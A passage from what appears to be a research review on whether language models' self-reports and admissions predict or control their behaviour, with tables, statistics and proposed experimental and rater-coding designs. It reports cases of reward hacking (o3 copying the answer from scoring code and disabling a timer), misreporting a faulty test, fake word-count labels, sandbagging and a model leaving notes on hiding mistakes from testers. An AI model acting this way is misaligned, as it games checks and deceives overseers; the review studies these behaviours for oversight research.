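- **Sycophancy:** answering a moral dilemma, then answering again after a user disagrees

For most pairs of trait and task, the expected direction of the association came from research on people. For example, more agreeable people tend to conform more. In the models, about 24% of the associations were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the expected direction, compared with the 50% that chance would give.

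Self-reports could still be related to behaviour given these figures, because only about 5% of associations would be significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. An association opposite to the human one could also help predict behaviour if it were consistent. But Han and colleagues found that the associations varied across traits, tasks and models, so there was no general rule for interpreting a model's answers.

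The larger models did somewhat better. For GPT-4o, 68% of associations were in the expected direction, and for Qwen3 235B, 82% were, though only Qwen's result was clearly above chance. If the tests were independent, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one of the 12 models would differ clearly from 50% by luck.

The design also left little variation in the questionnaire answers that could predict behaviour. The researchers calculated these shares by analysing each model separately, so the variation came from three system prompts, three temperatures (settings for how random the output is) and repeated runs. Chat training had reduced this variation further by making most self-reported traits steadier.

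In a second experiment, Han and colleagues prompted models to adopt an agreeable or a self-regulated persona. The models' questionnaire answers shifted strongly to match, but the agreeable persona had a weak and inconsistent effect on sycophancy, and the self-regulated persona had no significant effect on risk-taking.

### Asking about a specific behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether more specific questions would predict behaviour better. They based the questions on the theory of planned behaviour, in which a person's intention to do something depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. One item was "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", whereas a Big Five item might be about whether the model sees itself as cautious.

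Eleven models answered both kinds of questionnaire and did versions of the same four tasks. The researchers ran each model in 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt, once with the questionnaire and task in the same conversation and once with them in separate conversations. For each arrangement, they calculated correlations within each model. The table shows the average correlations for the specific questions. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one arrangement correlated with its behaviour in the other.

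| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour across the two arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Social bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

The specific questions averaged .40 on the first three tasks when asked in the same conversation as the task, similar to the figure for human intentions. The Big Five questions reached at most .07 on those tasks, even in the same conversation. The specific questions therefore predicted behaviour better, but much of their advantage depended on the shared conversation.

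In a shared conversation, the questionnaire can change behaviour. It came in two versions describing contrasting policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just been asked about. This best explains the sycophancy result, since models gave fairly similar self-reports in shared and separate conversations but behaved differently once the questionnaire was no longer in the prompt. The researchers also pooled the two versions and scored behaviour by how well it fitted the policy described, so the correlations mix differences between versions with differences between settings.

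Putting the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations is the more realistic test, because a user's request rarely comes with a questionnaire. The clearest positive result in this test was for honesty, where a model's attitude to calibrated confidence predicted how it handled confidence in the task. Kocielnik and colleagues call even this result provisional, because the two honesty policies were not opposites and the researchers could not run one of their checks for response style. Across all tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation between answers and behaviour.

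Self-reports also predicted social bias, but in the wrong direction. Models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias in a given setting made more stereotyped associations. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who show more bias when they try to suppress it.

Giving models a persona, one of 30 character descriptions, generally made their self-reports more stable across conversations. But none of the nine models that lacked a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and rated behaviour gained one, and the correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38.

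Kocielnik and colleagues add that differences between models' self-reports are associated with differences in their behaviour, which would make questionnaires useful for choosing a model. A larger comparison of models found little evidence of this association.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, started from the possibility that human personality traits describe language models poorly. He wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. For 240 of them, the model rated its agreement with a statement from 1 to 5. For the other 60, it chose one of four responses to a scenario. Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered every item 30 times, each time in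 a new conversation.

Contreras then used factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together. This produced five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Together they contain 100 agreement items. The groupings were nearly the same when he repeated the analysis on the other half of the runs.

To measure behaviour, he gave each model 20 everyday prompts, four for each scale, and collected five responses to each prompt, 2,500 in all. In one prompt, the user asks when the Roman Empire fell, and the model could add information nobody requested. In another, the user asks for thoughts on a plan to boil an expensive steak, and the model could defer to a bad idea.

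Three judge models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the responses, but none rated responses from its own developer's models. Another 151 people rated six responses each, giving 906 ratings of 300 responses. Contreras selected these 300 to cover every developer, every scale, and low, middle and high scores from the judge models. For each response, people and judge models rated five statements, one per scale. The statement for guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked."

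The table shows correlations across the 25 models. The last two columns concern noise in the measurements.

| Scale | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models | Reliability of human scores | Ceiling for self-report and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 | .47 | .68 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 | .31 | .55 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 | .62 | .78 |
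| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 | .50 | .70 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 | .31 | .56 |
| Mean | .09 | .13 | .51 | | |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. People and judge models agreed much better, at .51, so the raters were detecting real differences between models that the self-reports didn't reflect. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

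### Reliability and the ceiling on a correlation

A correlation can be low because the measurements are noisy. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in a set of scores that reflects real differences instead of noise. To estimate it for the human scores, Contreras randomly split each model's ratings into two halves, averaged each half, and correlated the two sets of averages across the 25 models. Half the ratings give a noisier score than all of them, so he adjusted the result with the Spearman–Brown formula, in which h is the correlation between the halves:

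reliability = 2h / (1 + h)

For guardedness, the reliability of .62 implies that the halves correlated at about .45, since 2 × .45 / 1.45 = .62.

Noise doesn't correlate with anything except by chance, so it limits how strongly two measures can be expected to correlate:

ceiling = √(reliability of self-report × reliability of human scores)

The guardedness questionnaire had a reliability of .975, so even if models described their guardedness perfectly, we would expect to observe a correlation of only about √(.975 × .62) = .78. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling gives −.14 / .78 = −.18, an estimate of the correlation without noise. Noise in the ratings therefore doesn't explain why the self-reports failed to predict them.

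The true ceilings may be lower than these estimates. Most responses had several raters, so ratings of the same response could fall in both halves. Each model's human score came from only 7 to 19 responses, so one unusually cautious response could raise both halves and make the score look more reliable than it is. The questionnaire's near-perfect reliability comes from giving the same items to the same models again. When Contreras compared the agreement items with the scenarios on the same topics, the models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07. Counting this mismatch as noise would lower the ceiling, but the mismatch is also a reason to distrust the self-reports.

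The prompts may also have hidden some agreement between self-reports and human ratings, because each human score averages ratings over all types of prompt. A question about the Roman Empire, for example, gives a model little reason to be guarded. On the four prompts written for guardedness, the correlation was .35, though its confidence interval just included zero.

### The exception for verbosity

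Verbosity had the highest correlation with human ratings, at .40, or 71% of its ceiling. The correlation's confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70, so this result alone is weak. In a separate analysis of each prompt, the correlation was positive on 13 of 20, and its average of .22 was significant (p = .008).

GPT-5.4 Nano may account for much of this correlation. Its questionnaire answers gave it by far the lowest verbosity score, 3.7 standard deviations below average, and people also rated it the least verbose. When Contreras left out each developer's models in turn, the correlation fell as low as .20.

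Self-reported verbosity also correlated at only .12 with the number of words in the responses. Many of the items concern preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help, which needn't add much length, so this low correlation is less contradictory than it seems. The questionnaire and the raters also used unusually similar statements for this scale. One item is about giving more background than the user asked for, and the raters judged whether the response gave more information than the user asked for. This similarity may partly explain why verbosity is the exception.

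The other five scales are harder to interpret because every item within a scale counts in the same direction. A model scores high on guardedness by agreeing with all 16 statements, and high on responsiveness by disagreeing with all 29. Those 29 include both following a user's instructions exactly and treating them only as a starting point. A model that tends to disagree with statements would therefore look responsive, however it treats users. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may make the scales look more consistent than they are. It could also help explain why they don't predict behaviour. That would be a fault in this questionnaire, and not necessarily in model self-reports generally.

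### When judge models agree with the self-reports

For responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at .53 with judge models' ratings but at only .18 with people's ratings. A researcher who used only judge models to check the questionnaire would have concluded that it worked fairly well. Contreras suggests that models may learn similar patterns in training for how a helpful assistant sounds, which could affect both how they describe themselves and how they rate others.

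Response length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the agreement between self-reports and judge models' ratings. The correlation rose to .67 after Contreras controlled for them. Length did strongly affect the judge models' ratings of verbosity, which correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for people's ratings.

The difference between .53 and .18 has a p-value of .04, but this is uncorrected and comes from only one of five scales. A standard correction for testing all five would require a p-value below .01. A few unusual models could also produce a difference this large, since there are only 25 models and many come from the same developers.

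Contreras also tested whether a single shared quality could explain all three sets of scores. If it did, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings would have to be at least the product of the other two correlations, .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed correlation is only .18, which suggests that self-reports and judge models' scores share something that people's ratings lack. But the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so a single shared quality could still explain the scores.

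The two sets of scores also aren't fully comparable, because the judge models scored all 2,500 responses and the human raters scored only 300. An earlier version of the analysis appeared to rule out a single shared quality, but it had failed to reverse the scores of some items, and correcting this weakened the result. The published figures are also inconsistent. The judge scores Contreras lists for each model correlate with self-reported responsiveness at only about .24, and with the human scores at about .10 instead of .59. The list may come from a different set of ratings, but the result needs checking against the released data.

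### Separate directions inside the model

Self-reports and behaviour might also diverge because different internal states control them. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They added the same steering vector to a model's activations while it answered a questionnaire and, in a separate prompt, while it made a risky choice. The questionnaires were a Big Five personality inventory and one about willingness to take risks in everyday life. For the risky choices, the model decided how many cards to turn over or how far to inflate a balloon that might burst.

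The effect depended on how the researchers built the vector. Vectors built from descriptions of personality or of risk-taking people changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of the 40 combinations with the two tasks. An effect counted as a change only if it was well outside the range produced by random vectors.

By contrast, vectors built from a model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, but their effects on self-reports were weak and inconsistent. A vector built from one task had only 7% as much effect on behaviour in the other task. The models may therefore have no general risk-taking tendency for a questionnaire to detect.

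Vectors built from task instructions, such as an instruction to flip as many cards as possible, often changed both self-reports and behaviour. But when the researchers removed the parts of these vectors that reflected surface cues, mainly references to large or small quantities, only 32% of the behavioural effect remained. Much of the apparent link between the two may have come from an instruction to choose bigger numbers.

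The vectors that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-reports. Removing the component each vector shared with the other group left 92% to 102% of its effect. In the earlier experiment on confidence, by contrast, a vector built from a model's stated confidence also changed whether the model abstained.

Vectors that are separate where they are added can still rely on the same later processing. The researchers tested this among vectors that changed the same output. While steering with one kind of vector, they removed the components of another kind from the model's activations at every layer. Steering then kept only 40% to 61% of its effect on behaviour, and vectors built from descriptions kept only 32% to 38% of their effect on self-reports. Some of this loss may come from disrupting the steps needed to produce any answer. The test doesn't show whether self-report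 and behaviour share later steps.

Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a vector for behaviour with one for self-report. When both vectors pointed towards risk, or both away from it, self-reports and choices moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, self-reports and choices moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, and in at least 69% for every model. In some of these cases, self-reported willingness to take risks fell while choices became riskier.

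## Why an admission does not show control

An admission, unlike an answer to a questionnaire, concerns a particular act or weakness. A model may report that it cheated on a test, ignored an instruction or tends to fail at a certain kind of task. Such a report does not show that the model can avoid the problem, though someone who assumed it did might respond by just telling the model to be more careful. The inference that a model can avoid a problem it knows about has four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

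| What has to be true | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The admission is accurate | Independent records of what the model did, including runs in which it did nothing wrong |
| What the admission expresses was available before the act | Reasoning that the model wrote before acting, or its answer to a question at that point |
| It predicts the act | How often the model acts that way when it has recognised the problem and when it hasn't |
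| Changing it changes the act | An experiment that adds, removes or alters it |

A smoker may truthfully say that a cigarette is bad for her and then light it. Nearly all smokers know that smoking is bad for them, so this knowledge does little to predict which of them will smoke today, and reminding them of it may not stop them. They may still be able to stop. Similarly, a model that admits to cheating and then cheats again has not acted on its admission, but it might with different training or a different prompt.

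### What o3 said about its own cheating

*Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting how a task is scored or set up, without doing the task as intended. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes several cases from tests of OpenAI's model o3. In one, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and METR compared its output with a known correct answer. The program searched the running scoring code for that answer and returned it. It also disabled a function that the scorer needed to time the program, so the program seemed to finish almost instantly.

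METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. The admission is accurate, but all ten answers concern a single plan. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks did fit the user's intention. METR gives no comparable figure for honest plans, so it is unclear whether o3 tends to answer "no" regardless of its plan.

The question also came after o3 had made the plan. METR came closer to testing whether having the information beforehand helps when it added instructions to the prompt for another task. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect, and o3 still planned a hack in most runs. When the prompt said the task would help scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. With only 20 runs per prompt, the true rate for that prompt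 could be from about 48% to 85%, so METR could have missed a moderate reduction.

METR's explanation is that training reinforces whatever gets a high score, and that its tests resemble the training environments. If so, o3 may have been able to do the task honestly but was not much inclined to. Even then, its admission does not show what it will do next time, which is what a person relying on the admission wants to know.

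A model can also recognise a problem before it acts, whereas in METR's example the admission came afterwards. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that nearly every agent that cheated knew what it was doing. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to convert temperatures using the standard formula, but a faulty test expected 100°C to equal 210°F instead of 212°F. In its reasoning, the model considered returning a number that equals 212 "but is seen as 210", and added that this "feels like cheating". It didn't tell the user plainly about the conflict, and instead reported that the code applied the documented formula and preserved the test's "calibration expectation".

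These cases suggest that the information was available before the act. The finding covers only agents that cheated, so it doesn't show whether having this information predicts cheating. An honest agent also has to recognise the conflict to tell the user that the test is wrong. If 95% of cheating agents and 95% of honest ones recognise it, recognition doesn't help predict which agents will cheat.

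Cheating may depend more on an internal state associated with a task going badly than on whether the model recognises that the task is impossible. *Breaking Bad* (2026) reports that steering a Qwen model away from this state cut cheating from 97% to 39%. At moderate steering strengths, the model still recognised that the tests were impossible to pass honestly.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to make accurate admissions. The model first answers a user as usual. In response to a system message, it then writes a report, called a confession, in which it lists the explicit and implicit instructions the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That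 score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model can be rewarded for an answer in which it cheated and again for admitting that it cheated.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to induce misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all runs, so it doesn't show what share of violations went unconfessed. If a model breaks instructions in 100 of 1,000 runs and fails to confess in 44 of them, the rate is 4.4%, but 44% of its violations go unconfessed. If it breaks instructions in 500 runs and again fails to confess in 44, the rate is still 4.4%, but only 8.8% of its violations go unconfessed.

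In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. The false labels could fool a grader that counted badly. In its confession, the model then reported that it had not followed the word counts.

An OpenAI experiment with similar tasks shows most clearly that a model's admissions can improve while its conduct gets worse. OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge model to reward both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its answers became less accurate according to a stronger evaluator. Meanwhile, its confessions improved until it admitted nearly all of its violations. A researcher who tracked only the confessions might have missed the decline in the answers.

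This result reflects the design, because the training didn't reward the model for using its confessions to improve its answers. OpenAI acknowledges this limit, writing that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it". The result therefore shows that accurate admissions can develop without control, but not that confessions could never help with control.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI followed this up with a newer version of the training, using a judge model to sort confessions made before and after it. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to report that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective, and less likely to report only that it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had not misbehaved, because even the untrained model seldom confessed to something it hadn't done.

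The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. According to the prompt, developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay under the limit. An admission can therefore describe an act accurately but omit the reason for it, which someone trying to prevent the act would most need to know.

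### Checking whether an admission is only a reading

Once a model has acted, it can reread what it wrote. Anyone can count the words in the letter and see that the labels are wrong, so the confession doesn't show that the model had detected the error while writing. The reasoning in that example is some evidence that it had, since the model wrote there that its counts "may not be exact". OpenAI also found that confessions work when the model answers without any written reasoning. The model may retain some information about how it produced the answer, or the answer alone may be enough to expose the problem.

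Giving the same transcript to another model can help show whether an admission draws on anything beyond the text. If the second model identifies the violations equally well, the text alone may explain the admission. Both models should see the same material, because a model that can read its own hidden reasoning has an unfair advantage over one that sees only the final answer. It also helps to have each model judge the other's transcripts, since one may be a better reader. The invented figures below show how often two models correctly judge whether a transcript contains a violation.

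| Reader | Transcripts by model A | Transcripts by model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 88% |
| Model B | 82% | 80% |

When judging transcripts, model A scores 8 points higher than model B both on the transcripts model A wrote and on those model B wrote, so authorship explains none of the difference. If model B instead scored 96% on its own transcripts, each model would outscore the other by 8 points on the transcripts it had written. That would be evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outsider with the same text lacks.

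Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can draw on its internal activations from when it wrote the answer, which an outside model can't. They leave open whether this makes confessions more accurate, and propose comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. That comparison alone could mislead if one model's violations were easier to spot, so the outside reader is also needed.

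*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses this kind of comparison for a simpler fact, the temperature at which a model generated a sentence. The researchers had the model reflect on its own sentence. They also gave the prompt and sentence to the same model as a separate prediction task, and to other models.

Results from related tests are mixed, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each model trained on data about itself and about the other, and predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. But *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that fine-tuned models explained their own internal processes better than other models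 explained them, even when the other model was more capable.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that a model's own explanation of its answer was consistently more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Access to hidden reasoning may account for some of this advantage, but Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, also showed it.

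Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether models could predict behaviour closer to the kind people want them to admit, including reward hacking and lying under pressure. They measured how often models showed each behaviour under different conditions, then asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at just .04. When they also saw records of their own behaviour under other conditions, the correlation rose to .19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached .28 with the same records, so the useful information was evidently in them.

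A model may judge its own actions less accurately than an outsider would. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) finds that models rate an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it themselves. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. If this bias also affects what models admit, their denials deserve less trust than their admissions.

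None of these studies applies the transcript test to confessions, so we still do not know how much confessions depend on privileged access. Even clear evidence of privileged access would concern only monitoring, not control.

### Telling models where they are weak

Another way to test the inference is to give models accurate information about their weaknesses before they act. *MIRROR* (Jason Wang, 2026) first measured the accuracy of 16 models on 5,000 questions in eight domains, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning. A domain counted as weak for a model if the model scored below its own median there. The models then did tasks with two components from different domains, and could attempt each component, use a tool or defer to somebody else.

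The experiment had four conditions. In the baseline, models received no information about their abilities. In the second, they saw their own scores from the first test, and in the third, they also received an instruction on how to act on those scores. In the fourth, software outside the model used the scores to enforce a constraint, sending components from weak domains to an outside resolver.

The main measure is the *confident failure rate*, the share of weak-domain components that a model attempted on its own and got wrong. It doesn't depend on stated confidence, despite its name. The table also shows how many components of all kinds the models attempted and how many of those they got right, a number calculated from Wang's published averages. The last two columns cover 11 of the 16 models.

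| Condition | Confident failure rate | Components attempted | Right answers among those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 89.8% | 36% |
| Own scores | 0.605 | 84.7% | 37% |
| Own scores and instruction | 0.514 | 76.5% | 38% |
| Outside constraint | 0.143 | 45.7% | 46% |

The models did not improve significantly when shown their own scores (p = 0.90). Adding the instruction did reduce failures significantly, which contradicts the statement in the paper's abstract that only the outside constraint was effective. But the last column suggests that failures fell mostly because the models skipped more components, without getting much better at choosing which ones to skip.

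The drop from 0.600 to 0.143 is also weaker evidence of good decisions than it seems. A component counts as a failure only if the model attempts it, so software that takes weak-domain components away from the model automatically lowers the rate. In a separate analysis of the baseline runs, routing every weak-domain component elsewhere lowered the rate to zero, and would have done so even if the model could have answered them all correctly.

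The constraint also reduced the share of all components that models answered correctly themselves, from 32.4% to 21.0%, as the share they did not attempt rose from 10.2% to 54.3%. Wang estimates that the models would have correctly answered 38.7% of the components they sent elsewhere, so sending the other 61.3% was justified. Choosing components at random would have done about as well, because models got 64% of their attempted components wrong in the baseline. Accuracy on attempted components rose from 36% to 46%, which suggests the constraint was more selective than random choice, but the two estimates may cover different models and tasks.

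Whether the constraint helps overall depends on how accurately the outside resolver handles the rest. If the resolver is always right, the share of components the whole system gets right rises from 42.6% to 75.3%. In a separate sample, resolvers were right only about half the time, and at that rate the share rises from an estimated 37% to 47%. As with the outside rule applied to RiskEval, any benefit comes from the combined system and is not evidence that the model regulates itself.

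Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control, not monitoring. The small effect of the scores supports this, but a score for a whole domain doesn't show whether a particular task is too hard. A model might reasonably attempt an easy arithmetic problem even if it is weak at arithmetic overall. The outside constraint applied to only two of the three task formats, where it cut failures by about 60%, not the 76% implied by the overall averages. Interface errors also left 28% of component records missing in one analysis. Most of the models tested are now old, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only proprietary frontier model among them.

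### Assigning the acknowledgment at random

MIRROR gives models information, but doesn't show what happens when models state the problem themselves. Testing this requires random assignment, which the comparison of flagged and silent responses lacked.

In the earlier blog post example, the system message required at least ten sentences and the user required fewer than five. For each run, the experimenter writes the opening of the model's response and lets the model continue. In one arm, the opening is "These two instructions about length contradict each other." In the other, it is a filler statement with the same number of tokens, such as a remark about the blog post's topic. Without the filler, any difference between the arms might come from starting with an extra sentence, regardless of its content. The acknowledgment must not mention which instruction has priority, since that would amount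 to a new instruction.

The experimenter then removes the opening, checks whether the rest has at least ten sentences, and compares the two arms. Every run has to stay in the arm it was randomly assigned to, even if the model later denies that there is a contradiction. Dropping those runs would bring back the differences that random assignment removed. The experiment should also include prompts without a conflict, because an acknowledgment might make the model stop and ask more often even when there is none.

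Suppose the model follows the system message in 120 of 400 runs with the filler (30%) and 144 of 400 with the acknowledgment (36%). The difference is 6 points, and its standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 400) = 0.033

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −0.5 to 12.5 points, so the acknowledgment may have had no effect or may have raised correct action by more than a third. The experiment would need about 960 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points. These calculations assume the runs are independent. If the runs come from only a few dozen prompts, the real uncertainty is greater, and it is better to use every prompt in both arms and compare the arms within each prompt.

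Changing the text an agent sees can have large effects on its behavior. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), agents worked on a problem after seeing either an empty record or one containing an accepted cheat. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated again, while 32% of the others cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The experiment didn't test acknowledgments, but it suggests that a text's effect can depend on whether it stays in the same conversation.

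An acknowledgment written by the experimenter may not produce the internal state a model is in when it flags a conflict spontaneously. A null result would show that the words don't help, but the state behind a spontaneous acknowledgment still might. Steering can test such a state directly, as in the abstention experiments. Alternatively, the experimenter can randomly ask the model either whether its instructions conflict or what the task is about. The model then writes its own acknowledgment, but the question may direct its attention to the conflict.

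### Admissions as alarms

An admission can be valuable even if it has no effect on the model's own choices. Someone who learns that a program copied its answer from the scoring code can reject the program, and software can stop an agent from submitting anything if its reasoning mentions cheating. For these uses, the admission only needs to be accurate and early enough for others to act on it.

Training can make admissions much more useful in this way. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) trained models to report their own lies and then questioned them about hidden objectives. Detection was almost perfect, with an F1 score of 0.98, while a baseline model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. However, *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* (Chaurasia, Tan and Li) reports that this training made models commit more factual errors on questions similar to the training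 questions. Half of the training conversations contain a lie, so the model may learn to lie as well as to admit it.

Developers can also use self-reports in training. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), honest solutions that passed hidden tests made up 3–6% of attempts with ordinary training, and 17–18% at most settings when training included a penalty based on the model's self-report. The self-report led to better conduct here, but through a penalty imposed from outside the model. The penalty also reduced the reward for honest solutions, which had an average self-report score of 0.30, compared with 0.007 from HACKTRACE's own detector.

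Penalising admissions is also risky because a model can avoid the penalty by hiding what it did. METR gives a similar warning about penalising hacks that a monitor detects, and OpenAI's confession training avoids the problem by never holding a confession against the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often left instructions for future versions on how to hide its mistakes from testers. METR suggests fixing the scoring code when a monitor finds a hack, instead of punishing the model. This removes the opportunity to cheat, whether or not the model could have resisted it.

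## What human raters should judge, and which responses they should see

Most of the comparisons so far depend on labels, such as whether a response flags a conflict or which instruction it follows. Judge models and keyword rules supplied many of those labels, and researchers can check them by having people rate some of the same responses. Raters can make these judgments by reading the response, but they can't judge what the model internally "knew" because they see only the text.

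The codebook, the written rules that raters apply, should therefore ask only about the text. Raters can tell from the text whether a response says that two instructions can't both be followed, but not whether the model noticed the conflict. A label's name can mislead even when its definition is sound. Lee and colleagues, who gave models two opposed personas, used the label "spontaneous awareness" for any response that noted a tension between the two sides, however briefly. If two raters agree on that label, they have established only that the response contains such a remark. Finding out whether the remark reflects a state that also guides the model's choice takes an experiment, such as steering or random assignment.

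Some labels don't need a human rater. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), nine practitioners graded model outputs, and several distrusted their own grades on criteria that software could check better, such as word counts. Code can count the sentences in the earlier blog post example, which has two conflicting length limits. People are more useful for deciding whether a remark acknowledges the conflict, or which of two personas an answer favours.

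### Separate codes for the report and the act

Each response needs one code for what it reports and another for what it does. For the report, Lee and colleagues distinguish explicit acknowledgment (the response states that both demands can't be fully met), implicit acknowledgment (it notes a tension without stating that both can't be fully met) and no acknowledgment. For the blog post, the action codes could be: follows the system message's limit, follows the user's limit, gives two separate versions, follows neither limit, and makes no attempt.

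Action codes also need rules for mixed cases. Lee and colleagues count a response as taking the buyer's side if it answers as the buyer, even if it briefly mentions the seller's view.

Lee and colleagues had the judge model assign both codes in one pass, after reading the whole response. This can create a link between report and act that isn't in the responses. Suppose 100 responses flag the conflict and 100 don't, and in each group 30 clearly follow the system message and 20 are borderline, perhaps because a heading might count as the tenth sentence. A rater impressed by the acknowledgments might accept 15 of the borderline responses in the first group but only 5 in the second. The model would then seem to follow the system message 45% of the time when it flags the conflict and 35% when it doesn't, although the two groups behave identically.

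To prevent this, different people should apply the two codes, and neither group should see the part of the response that the other group codes. Someone else should first separate remarks about the instructions from the attempt at the task. If the two can't be separated, the report raters can read the whole response as long as they don't know which instruction had priority, because then they can't tell whether the model chose correctly. A request for clarification is both a report and an act, so it is best counted separately.

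Raters also shouldn't see the model's name or the judge model's label, because either could sway them. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) hid both in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, when they rated sentences that nine open models had written from short lists of facts. Some of the facts were true, some had been made false by swapping names or dates, and some were about invented people and places. They rated each text from 1 to 5 on how faithful it was to its list, whether or not the list was true.

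The experimental condition is also worth hiding, even from a judge model. When Kochelka and colleagues told the judge DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview which kind of facts it was looking at, its average score rose by 0.15 points and its agreement with the human ratings fell. It changed 23.5% of its scores, compared with 11.1% when they reran the same prompt. The scores of another judge, Kimi K3, changed little more than they did on a rerun.

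### Piloting the codebook

Raters often discover what they mean by a criterion only after applying it. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, nine practitioners graded the output of a prompt that extracted names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept outputs whose entries were mostly proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift* and conclude that nobody can fully settle the criteria before seeing outputs.

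The study was small, and its participants were working out their own criteria, so raters with an agreed codebook may drift less. But a change like the one to the proper-noun rule is a particular danger in studies of acknowledgment. Raters who read hundreds of vague hedges may start counting them as acknowledgments because the models produce so few clear acknowledgments.

A pilot should use responses that won't be in the final sample. The raters code them, discuss the difficult cases and revise the rules, which then stay fixed. If a new kind of case later forces a change, the raters must review everything they have already coded. Kochelka and colleagues, for example, extended their guidelines as unclear cases came up, then reviewed all their scores using the completed version.

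The pilot should produce a list of borderline examples. These are invented ones for the blog post.

| Remark in the response | Report code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "I was told to write at least ten sentences, so I can't keep this under five." | Explicit | One instruction rules out the other, though the word "conflict" doesn't appear |
| "You wanted something short, but I also had to be thorough." | Implicit | It sets two demands against each other without saying that both can't be met |
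| "I hope this length works for you." | None | It is a hedge that names no conflict |
| "Here is your post, in ten sentences." | None | It mentions one instruction and gives no sign of the other |
| "Travel writers always have to balance detail and brevity." | None | It is about writing in general, not about the instructions |
| "You asked for both a formal and a chatty tone." | Other | It describes a conflict that the experimenter didn't plant |

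A keyword search for "conflict" or "contradict" would miss the first example. The codebook should also record whether each remark comes before or after the blog post.

### How far two raters agree

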